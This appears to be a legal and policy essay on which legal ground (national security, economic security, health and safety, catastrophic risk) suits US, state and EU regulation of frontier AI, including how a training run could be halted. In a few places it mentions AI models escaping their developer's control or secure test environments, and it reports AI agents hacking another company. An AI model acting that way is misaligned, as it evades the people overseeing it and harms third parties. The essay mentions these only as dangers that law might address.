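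If the Act lapses again, agencies cannot award new rated contracts, although they can arguably still place orders under existing ones, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, including one on voluntary agreements between companies.

A bill to renew the Act until 2031 passed a House committee in April 2026 by 41 votes to none. Under the bill, the president could no longer place priority orders without a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would give the president more kinds of crisis to cite. The maximum fine for refusing to give information would rise to $100,000.

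Trump has continued to use the Act as it stands. On 22 October he found that oil production and refining were essential to national defence, which allows the government to subsidise them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The United States was already the world's largest producer of crude oil, but war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and elections were 12 days away. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The oil finding supports his argument, though responding to a wartime interruption of world energy supplies is closer to the Act's original purpose than many of its other recent uses.

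### Stopping a training run

Suppose an American company is two months into a training run at its own data centre in Texas. Intelligence officials tell the president that the finished model could probably help someone design a pathogen, and the president wants to stop the run that night. Mark and Scher suggest that emergency law may allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but they do not work out how.

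The emergency economic powers fit this case badly because the company, the chips and the laboratory are all American. The president could establish a threat from abroad by saying that a foreign government was planning to steal the weights, but the order would still have to concern property in which a foreigner has an interest. A large developer may well have foreign shareholders, and courts have read "any interest" broadly. But if a foreign pension fund's small stake were enough, the president could use the Act to run almost any large American company, and the justices who rejected the tariffs would be unlikely to accept that.

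The same powers would work much better against a Chinese company renting American servers for its training run. The president could prohibit the transaction, which is what the Act is for. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and in January 2024 Commerce proposed using the Act to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The exemption for informational materials would probably not help the Chinese company, because the order would stop it from using the servers without restricting anything it had published.

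The president has even less authority under public health law. After *Alabama Realtors*, a CDC order would almost certainly fail, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen is not itself a source of infection, and training a model is less directly linked to an outbreak than evicting a tenant is. OSHA could act on a danger to the developer's own staff, such as faulty wiring in the data centre, but not on a danger that everyone in the country shares.

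Under the Defense Production Act, the president could demand a full account of the training run the same evening, probably lawfully. Stopping the run would be harder. Officials could place a rated order for so much computing time that the company had no chips left for training, and the Tepezza shortage shows that a rated order can lawfully displace other work. However, the regulations let a company refuse an order for a service it does not provide, so a developer that uses its chips only for its own models could decline. If the company did sell computing time, a judge might ask why the government wanted it, and an order for calculations that nobody needed would be a pretext.

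The allocation power in the Defense Production Act is the president's best legal basis for a domestic halt. The Institute for Law & AI describes how officials might allocate advanced chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or tell other companies to put different work first. Such chips are scarce, and the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protection against a biological attack. But the Institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. Officials would be using a law for obtaining supplies to stop a company from making something, with billions of dollars at stake, and the major questions doctrine weighs against a power that is new and very large. The government would lose under Justice Gorsuch's version of the doctrine and would probably lose under Justice Barrett's. Its chances would be better if it could show that the military needed those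 particular chips.

Lawfare also considers the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the president wartime control over radio and wire communications, as a basis for compulsory vetting of models, but quickly dismisses it. The remaining possible basis is the president's own constitutional authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ordered him to return them in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no statute allowed the seizure and the Constitution alone did not give him that power. An attack already under way might be different, since presidents have more freedom to repel one, but that freedom would not extend to acting on a forecast about an unfinished model.

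The company could also agree to stop. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies to help national defence, and a company that follows one has a defence against antitrust claims. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause large training runs together or to agree on a pace. The provision allowing these agreements is one of those in the Act that never expire. Because the agreements are voluntary, they avoid most of the legal problems, but they would not bind a developer that refused to sign.

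An unlawful order might still delay the company for a long time. Two lower courts ruled against Trump's tariffs in the spring of 2025, but those rulings were on hold until the Supreme Court decided the case (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying the tariffs for most of another year. The vaccine rule, by contrast, lasted only about ten weeks. The developer in Texas could save a copy of its half-trained model and resume training after winning in court, but by then a competitor might have finished a better one.

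## Who may act on which ground: states, the European Union and trade treaties

The ground for a measure helps determine which government may adopt it. Texas could stop a training run at a data centre inside its borders more easily than the president could, because a state may pass almost any law that protects its residents' health and safety, provided the law respects constitutional rights. The state does not need an emergency or permission from Congress. Lawyers call this general authority the police power, and Massachusetts used it to require the smallpox vaccination that Henning Jacobson resisted. But Texas could not decide which countries may buy the finished model, because the Constitution gives defence and foreign trade to the federal government.

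### Where state power stops

A state that makes its own foreign policy usually loses in court. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in 2000 because Congress had passed milder sanctions and given the president power to adjust them. A state that tried to ban Chinese customers from using an American AI model would face the same objection.

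Congress can also take over subjects that the states would otherwise regulate, because it has power over commerce between them. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and it can happen in three ways:

1. Congress says in a statute that the states may not act.
2. Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that judges infer it left the states no room. Lawyers call this occupying the field.
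3. A state law conflicts with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

If states have traditionally regulated the subject, judges presume that Congress left their laws alone unless it clearly meant to displace them.

### California's ban on new reactors

In the 1970s American nuclear plants were filling their storage pools with spent fuel, and the federal government had not approved a permanent way to dispose of it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the government approved one. Two utilities sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

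The justices found that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, except for a few powers Congress had expressly given to the states. A state ban based on fear of radiation would therefore be void. But Congress had let the states decide whether they needed a new power station, what kind to build and how much to charge customers. Nuclear waste raised both safety and economic concerns. Spent fuel might leak and harm people, but full storage pools might also force a plant to shut down, and that risk would make nuclear power an unpredictable investment.

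California said its concern was cost. A committee of its legislature had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The utilities had reason to doubt this, because the law set no limit on what a disposal method could cost. Legislators had also written it as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that proposed a similar ban because of the danger to California's land and people. The Court nevertheless accepted the state's "avowed economic purpose". It pointed out that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and it saw little point in looking for the true motive because California could have refused each new plant separately on economic grounds.

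If voters had approved Proposition 15 instead of rejecting it, California would have had much the same ban, but by the Court's reasoning it would have been unlawful. Justice Harry Blackmun disagreed in a separate opinion in *Pacific Gas & Electric* and would have let a state refuse new plants even because of safety fears. Tarlock, in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, approves of the result but criticises the Court for giving so little guidance on preemption. Under the ruling, states benefit from careful drafting, but a court that tried to establish what dozens of legislators really wanted would often be guessing. When the Supreme Court let Virginia keep a ban on uranium mining in 2019, three of the six justices in the majority warned against searching for hidden motives.

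Federal control of nuclear safety also left state courts free to punish companies for running plants carelessly. Karen Silkwood, a worker at an Oklahoma plutonium plant, was contaminated in 1974, and a jury later awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal law did not prevent such an award, even though Oklahoma could not write safety rules for the plant.

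### Three state laws on frontier models

No federal statute occupies the field of AI safety. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models created a voluntary review, which displaces no state law, so states have been free to regulate. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

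California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and to report critical incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require third-party audits.

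These laws deal with many of the dangers that federal officials treat as matters of national security. California's covers the risk that a model could escape its developer's control, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a biological weapon. California can call this a public safety matter because its residents would be among the victims, and the federal government can call it a national security matter because the attacker might be a foreign state. Both descriptions are accurate, so the type of danger does not determine which government should regulate it.

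A state can read a developer's safety plan and fine the company for ignoring it, but it has no classified intelligence about foreign attackers and no laboratory that can lawfully test a model for information about nuclear weapons. The three laws mostly require disclosure, which needs no such intelligence or testing.

*Pacific Gas and Electric* suggests what a state might still do if Congress took over AI safety regulation. Data centres need land and a lot of electricity, both of which states have long regulated. A state that could no longer set safety rules for a training run might refuse to connect the data centre to the grid on the ground that it would raise household bills, and a court might accept that reason without asking whether legislators were really worried about AI. The precedent might not apply, however, because the Atomic Energy Act expressly preserved state authority over electricity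 and an AI statute might not.

### Washington's attempts to displace them

The first and broadest attempt, led by Senator Ted Cruz in 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of it from a budget bill (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

In December 2025 Trump tried to do part of this without Congress. He told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones and withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states that had them. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal preemption, and by June the effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

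An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To overturn one, the Justice Department must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It could argue that a state interferes with interstate commerce when it regulates a model that customers use everywhere. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have ruled against any of the three frontier laws.

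In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a statute barring states from regulating AI development, which it called an "interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications", according to Alston & Bird (2026). States could keep their general laws, including those protecting children and consumers, and their zoning rules for data centres. The argument for barring state regulation has some force for export controls or secret testing, where 50 policies would be unworkable. It is much weaker for rules requiring a published safety plan, which does not conflict with anything the federal government is doing.

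### The FRONTIER Act from July to December

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models. Critics objected that development is the stage that matters most for safety, Broadband Breakfast reported.

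On 23 July the two introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal duties. In Trahan's press release, which Capitol Releases reproduced, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption.

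The bill was narrower than the June draft but possibly longer-lasting, because the summary does not mention a three-year limit on preemption. The meaning of "new" is also unclear. California's law was already in force, so its duties were arguably not new, yet the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A court would have had to decide which reading Congress intended.

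California saved its nuclear ban by stating an economic purpose, but a state could not have avoided the FRONTIER Act so easily. The bill identifies the duties that states may not impose, so a judge could compare them with what a state law requires companies to do. Illinois could not keep an audit for catastrophic risk by saying that its purpose was to protect investors, but it could probably still require an audit of how a chatbot interacts with children.

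On 19 November, Trahan changed course and outlined a revised bill that would displace only state laws less protective than the federal one, "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A week later she had not published the text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main frontier bills before Congress on 4 December would preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not formally joined her revised bill.

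The November elections help explain the shift. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Representative Ted Lieu, who joins their House leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had shared privately with members of Congress, takes the older approach. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

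Developers have a reasonable complaint about overlapping state rules, since they train a model once and sell it in every state. California normally gives them 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. These laws apply mainly to a few very large companies, and California lets its officials accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own. The case for a federal ceiling on state rules would be much stronger if states began to license models and one approved a release that another prohibited.

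### What the EU leaves to national capitals

The European Union divides these powers almost the other way round. Its central institutions have wide authority over products sold in the single market, including their safety, while Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The AI Act follows this division by excluding AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

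The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. Suppose a company makes software that recognises people in drone footage. If it sells the software only to an army, the Act does not apply. If the company also sells the software to the police, it must follow the Act's rules for police use. If the army later lends its copy to the police, the Act applies from then on.

The exclusion covers some of the most dangerous uses of AI. The Act has no rules for a weapon that chooses its own targets or for an intelligence agency's analysis of intercepted messages, even if a private company does the work. In a European version of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, both uses that Anthropic refused could fall outside the Act. Developers of general-purpose models must still manage systemic risk if they sell to ordinary customers. Whether this duty applies to a model built only for a defence ministry is less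 certain, because the exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention models separately.

Other laws cover some of what the AI Act's national security exclusion leaves out. National constitutions still apply, and so does the European Convention on Human Rights, which limits surveillance. The EU's Court of Justice has also refused to let governments escape EU law simply by citing national security. In 2020 it ruled that EU privacy law applied when France and Belgium made telecoms companies keep customers' data for security purposes. That reasoning may be less useful under the AI Act, because its exclusion covers private companies as well as public bodies.

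The EU also has no official with the power that Howard Lutnick used in June 2026. It has a common list of dual-use exports, but national authorities issue the licences, as the Dutch did for the bird flu paper. If a European model posed an urgent threat to national security, the response would be up to its home government, and the other 26 member states could not force it to act.

### Oil and gravel

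Member states cannot make a measure lawful just by calling it security, because the Court of Justice decides what public security means in EU law. Two cases about raw materials show how the Court separates security from economics.

In the early 1980s the Irish government owned the country's only oil refinery and required importers to buy up to 35 per cent of their petroleum products from it, at prices set by a minister. The importers objected that this restricted trade with other member states. In *Campus Oil* (1984) the Court accepted that Ireland could rely on public security, because without petroleum a country's institutions and essential services would stop working and its people might not survive. The scheme also kept a state-owned company in business, but this economic benefit did not make it unlawful if security justified it. Ireland could not require importers to buy more than was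 needed to keep a minimum supply in a crisis.

Hungary made a similar argument about a quarry in 2023. A minister had stopped Xella, a Hungarian company, from buying the quarry's operator because Xella's chain of owners ran through Germany and Luxembourg to Bermuda. He feared that local builders might lose their supply of gravel, sand and clay. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected his argument because supplying builders is not a "fundamental interest of society", unlike securing petroleum, telecoms and energy, and the sale posed no "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" (*The objective of ensuring the supply of gravel, sand and clay*, 2023). According to CEJE (2023), a European law centre in Geneva, purely economic grounds, such as promoting the national economy, can never justify restricting one of the EU's basic freedoms. A member state also cannot decide the scope of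 public security alone, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDI Screening*.

America's Section 232 tariff on kitchen cabinets would almost certainly fail this test, because lost jobs or sales are not enough. AI is a harder case. Suppose France required its hospitals to buy a fifth of their AI services from a French developer, so that they would have a supplier if the US government cut off American models again. A German competitor could challenge the rule. France could cite the Fable shutdown to show that the threat is genuine, but it would also have to show that hospitals could not function without these services. In 2026, most hospitals could function without them. France's argument will become stronger if hospitals come to depend on AI as they depend on electricity.

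*Xella* concerned only the freedom of companies established in the EU, including those with foreign owners. Direct investment from outside comes under a separate EU regulation, which lets governments consider the effects on critical technologies, including AI and semiconductors.

### Security and health in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, forbids most import bans, export restrictions and discrimination between trading partners. It has separate exceptions for health and security, but none for economic security.

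| | Health: Article XX(b) | Security: Article XXI(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted measure | One "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" | One that a country "considers necessary" for its "essential security interests" |
| Who judges necessity | The WTO panel | Mainly the country itself |
| Further condition | No arbitrary discrimination or disguised restriction on trade | Must relate to nuclear materials, supplies for armed forces, or war or another international emergency |

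A dispute over China's rare-earth exports shows how strict the health exception is. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's export limits in 2012, and China defended its export duties partly as protection against pollution from mining. In 2014 a WTO panel held that the exception was not available for these duties and that, even if it were, China had not shown they were necessary to protect health. An export duty applies only to foreign buyers, so it does nothing to reduce pollution from mining metal for Chinese factories. China removed the duties in 2015. It cited national security when it restricted rare-earth exports again ten years later.

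### Transit, steel and chips

No WTO panel ruled on the security exception until 2019, when one decided a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. From January 2016 Russia had stopped Ukraine from sending goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail directly across the Russia-Ukraine border. Russia argued that the exception was "totally self-judging", as Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) puts it, and that the panel had no jurisdiction. According to extracts in the WTO's *Russia* (2019), the United States agreed, telling the panel that it "lacks the authority to review" a security claim, while China said that the panel did have jurisdiction.

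The panel ruled that a country may judge what is necessary but not whether the circumstances listed in the treaty exist. Otherwise the list would have no purpose. An emergency means armed conflict, the threat of it, or a serious crisis or instability in or around a state. Allen & Overy's *WTO issues ruling on Russian sanctions on Ukraine* notes that political or economic differences alone do not amount to an emergency. The country must also act in good faith and explain its security interests, and its measure must be plausibly connected to those interests.

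Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been close to war since 2014. It said very little about its reasons, and the panel required little explanation because the emergency was so severe. Russia also had an obvious economic motive, since the restrictions began on the day a trade agreement between Ukraine and the EU took effect. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) argues that the panel should have examined Russia's economic motives more strictly.

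China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, and in December 2022 the panels ruled that the exception did not cover the tariffs because a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations. The Commerce Department's finding of a threat to national security had been enough under Section 232, which takes weakness in the domestic economy into account, but the treaty exception requires something close to a crisis between states.

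The Biden administration rejected the rulings and kept most of the tariffs. American officials maintain that every country must judge its own security, a position that goes back to 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls. GATT members rejected that complaint by 17 votes to 1. The American position is hard to reconcile with a treaty that lists the permitted circumstances, but the United States can keep the rulings from binding it without winning that argument, because a ruling under appeal has no binding force. In January 2023 it appealed the steel rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocks new appointments.

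In December 2022, China complained that the October chip controls broke WTO rules on export restrictions and discrimination. The complaint began with formal consultations, after which China could have asked for a panel. As of early December 2026, no panel or ruling is publicly known.

The United States would have a better defence than it had for steel. The exception covers goods supplied indirectly to a "military establishment", and advanced chips can train military models. But the controls also apply to Chinese companies with no known military customers, and another panel found in 2022 that tensions between the United States and China over Hong Kong did not amount to an emergency. Allowing sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent of their value would also make it harder to argue that the restrictions are essential to security. China might not welcome a strict ruling, because the United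 States could use it against the rare-earth licences that China now defends on the same ground.

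## Which ground fits frontier AI

American and Chinese officials both describe their trade restrictions as national security measures, partly because the trade treaty has no exception for economic security. Officials choosing a ground for AI rules may likewise be tempted to pick whichever one gives them the most freedom. They would choose better by writing out the argument for each ground and checking whether its assumptions hold for frontier models.

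### The argument from attack

The case for national security runs as follows:

1. Frontier models can help an enemy carry out a serious attack.
2. The government knows more about enemies than companies or courts do, and it can act within hours.
3. Whoever has the best evidence and the fastest tools should decide which models come out.
4. The government should therefore control their release.

The danger of hacking attacks is now well established. Anthropic's Mythos changed minds in Congress as well as in the White House. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos's abilities moved her to support a bill on frontier models, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Evidence about biological weapons is harder to get because nobody can responsibly test a model by letting someone use it to build a complete weapon.

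The government's advantage in evidence is smaller than the argument implies. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign army wants to break into power stations, but the developer usually knows more about what its model can do. The main question in the Fable dispute was whether a failed filter gave attackers anything new. That depends on what models can do, and only Anthropic published its tests. The government does have an advantage in speed, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers.

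Even with the best evidence, officials could use their power for other purposes. Suppose a president lobbied a chipmaker's board to reinstate its chief executive while his government was deciding what the company could sell to China. The lobbying would not prove that he had relaxed the chip rules for the company, but if the criteria were secret, a competitor could not check whether it would get the same treatment.

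National security law is also poorly suited to accidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Export law depends on which foreigner receives a technology, and emergency economic powers require a foreign interest in some property. A model that escapes its developer's control inside the United States may involve neither, even if it does as much damage as an enemy would. Trump's June order avoids this problem because it focuses on how well a model can hack, regardless of who is using it, but companies take part voluntarily.

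An American order cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its model weights. But the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking in July 2026, so holding back an American release can deny attackers the best tools for some months. Defenders can use that time to repair their software if they get the model first. The risk of attack is therefore a better argument for a temporary limit, with early access for defenders, than for permanent control.

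### The argument from dependence

Economic security starts from a different worry:

1. A country that relies on foreign chips or models can lose them when a foreign government chooses.
2. A country that leads in AI gains wealth and military strength that its rivals cannot easily match.
3. The government should therefore protect the country's supplies and its lead.

Losing supplies from abroad is a real danger, as Anthropic's Canadian customers learned in June. But the United States depends on other countries for chips, not for frontier models. That dependence justifies building chip factories, but it gives the country very little reason to test what a model can do.

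The value of a lead is harder to measure. Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Rising share prices make investors richer but don't necessarily make the country safer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the group chose its own assumptions. Even a sound estimate of what rules cost would be incomplete without the losses they might prevent, such as the tax revenue lost if an attack closed the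 banks for a week.

The larger problem is that people can accept the whole argument and still disagree about regulation. When Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released their draft bill in June 2026, Trahan defended it by citing AI's threats to national security, safety and the workforce. Another sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, warned on the same occasion against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. Anyone who argues for restraint on economic security grounds has to show that a disaster would set the country back further than the rule would. That requires evidence about disasters, which has to come from one of the other grounds.

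### The argument from injury

Public health and safety puts the burden on the developer:

1. A model can injure people through an attack, an accident or ordinary use.
2. Its developer knows most about it and profits from selling it.
3. The developer should therefore show that the model is acceptably safe before selling it.

This argument covers more kinds of harm than the others. A regulator does not have to decide whether a hospital system failed because of a spy or a bug. The difficulty is that "acceptably safe" means little without a way to measure safety.

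*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed a numerical risk limit for nuclear power. He suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. That would allow 34,000 deaths a year in a country of 340 million, and Starr wanted designers to aim for far fewer. AI developers lack the failure data that reactor engineers have, so they may be unable to prove that a model meets any numerical limit. If so, a regulator would have to either refuse every model or accept weaker evidence.

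Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing risk. Individual risk, in the modern definition, is one person's chance of dying in a year. Societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. Suppose a companion chatbot contributes to 50 suicides across the country in a year, while another model helps someone release a poison that kills 50 people in one afternoon. The average individual risk is the same in both cases, but only the poisoning is a mass disaster. Health regulators have more experience finding patterns in scattered deaths than dealing with a kind of disaster that has never happened.

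Models also change while a regulator writes standards and hires inspectors. Health laws can include emergency powers that make this delay less of a problem. The Secretary of Health can already suspend sales of a dangerous medicine before holding a hearing. A new regulator could have a similar power from its first day and spend the next year developing its tests.

### Calling something a threat to survival

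*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, offers a theory of why governments find security such an attractive ground for regulation. In the process it calls securitisation, someone with authority claims that something people value, such as a state or a way of life, faces a threat to its existence. The claim alone is only a "securitising move". If the audience accepts it, the move succeeds and leaders can take measures that would normally be out of bounds, such as acting in secret or skipping a vote.

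The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. A real threat can justify exceptional measures, but a leader can also win support for them with a false one. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about drawbacks and change their minds.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited national security in his letter to Anthropic, and the company lost the use of its product without a hearing. Lutnick did not have to convince an audience before taking this exceptional measure, because Congress had exempted export controls from most ordinary procedure decades earlier, making such measures routine.

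The people who use the most alarming language about AI are mostly asking for ordinary legislation. In September 2026 Senator Adam Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years", and he called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", yet his administration had switched off a company's models three months earlier. The theory is therefore a poor guide to who will take exceptional measures over AI. It is more useful as a warning to look at which procedures someone wants to skip, however calm or frightening their language.

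### Whether security language lowers standards

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that AI companies and some safety groups cite an arms race with China and speculative dangers to human existence to hurry AI into military systems and critical infrastructure. No government has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, so in practice the companies decide. The companies also use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", more loosely than engineers do. This can make a system sound as carefully tested as an aircraft even though nobody has measured it against an agreed limit. The armed forces could become less secure as a result, because an enemy can exploit unreliable software.

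One reply is that a security race does not have to lower safety standards. In the history that Khlaaf and Myers West tell, Starr worked out his limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and he supported the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Treating everyone who fears extinction as an ally of fast deployment is also unfair, since many of them want governments to slow the technology down.

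Their point about who sets the limit still holds. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and elected institutions should decide whether to accept it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave much of that decision to licensed private assessors. The largest developers would have to hire one to check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives no maximum risk, so a developer that expected its model to cure several cancers could use that benefit to justify a great deal of risk. A nuclear regulator is not allowed to weigh benefits against risk in this way when it sets the minimum standard for a reactor.

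In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the security debate concentrates on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglects what armies already do with AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. Commercial models learn from personal data, which an army could use to find people. The paper suggests removing such data from training and perhaps keeping military systems separate from commercial models. Its authors also doubt that limits on weights or computing power would protect anyone, partly because distillation can copy a model's abilities without its weights. But a distilled copy is usually worse than stolen weights, so protecting the weights still helps.

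### What persuades the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how alarming language about AI affects people's worries. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms throughout. This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't crowd out concern about immediate harms. It is weaker evidence about support for laws, because a worried person may still distrust the official who would hold the power.

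Polls show that Americans want more regulation of AI, but not which reason persuades them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65 per cent of respondents (77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans) said the government had done too little to regulate AI. To compare the grounds, researchers would have to describe the same licensing rule to several randomly chosen groups and give each group a different reason for it. Politicians who claim that only security arguments persuade voters need that kind of evidence.

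### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Lawmakers have increasingly turned to a fourth ground, catastrophic risk, which is defined by the size of the harm and not by who causes it. California's frontier model law, SB 53, has the most influential definition. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute substantially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

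- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 uses the definition mainly to specify which dangers a developer's published safety plan must address, and it does not let California block a model.

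The definition combines parts of the older grounds. The weapons come from national security, the deaths and injuries come from public safety, and the billion-dollar threshold makes property damage a separate category. The definition also covers accidents, so if a model escaped its developer's control and shut down a power grid, officials would not need to find a foreign enemy or prove that the developer had broken a promise to customers.

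The law's threshold is less precise than it looks, because it sets the size of the harm but not the probability. It excludes an accident that would almost certainly kill 40 people, but it might include a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million, because the law does not define how likely a "material" risk must be. Officials and developers could therefore agree on everything a model might do and still disagree about whether the risk is material.

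The single-incident condition also excludes harms that accumulate across separate incidents. Fifty suicides linked to a chatbot over a year would not count, and forty separate hospital hacks costing $30 million each might not either, although together they would cost $1.2 billion. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft omitted this condition, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but their July bill restored it. That bill is broader than SB 53 on hacking because it includes help with a cyber weapon even when a human directs the attack. Both exclude lawful federal government activity, so a military targeting system could kill hundreds of civilians without counting as a catastrophic risk. Khlaaf and colleagues criticised a similar omission in 2024.

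Proposals in Congress have not always separated catastrophic risk from other concerns. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would create a federal testing programme, lists dangers to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets in one sentence. By October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell was proposing federal standards specifically for AI able to cause catastrophic harm, including agents that escape from secure test environments. She also wants an emergency line to China for serious AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The line is easier to justify on grounds of catastrophic risk than national security, because an escaped model could harm both countries and they could set up the line without declaring themselves enemies.

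### Three bills

Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model, but under different conditions. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines government safety standards with an emergency power.

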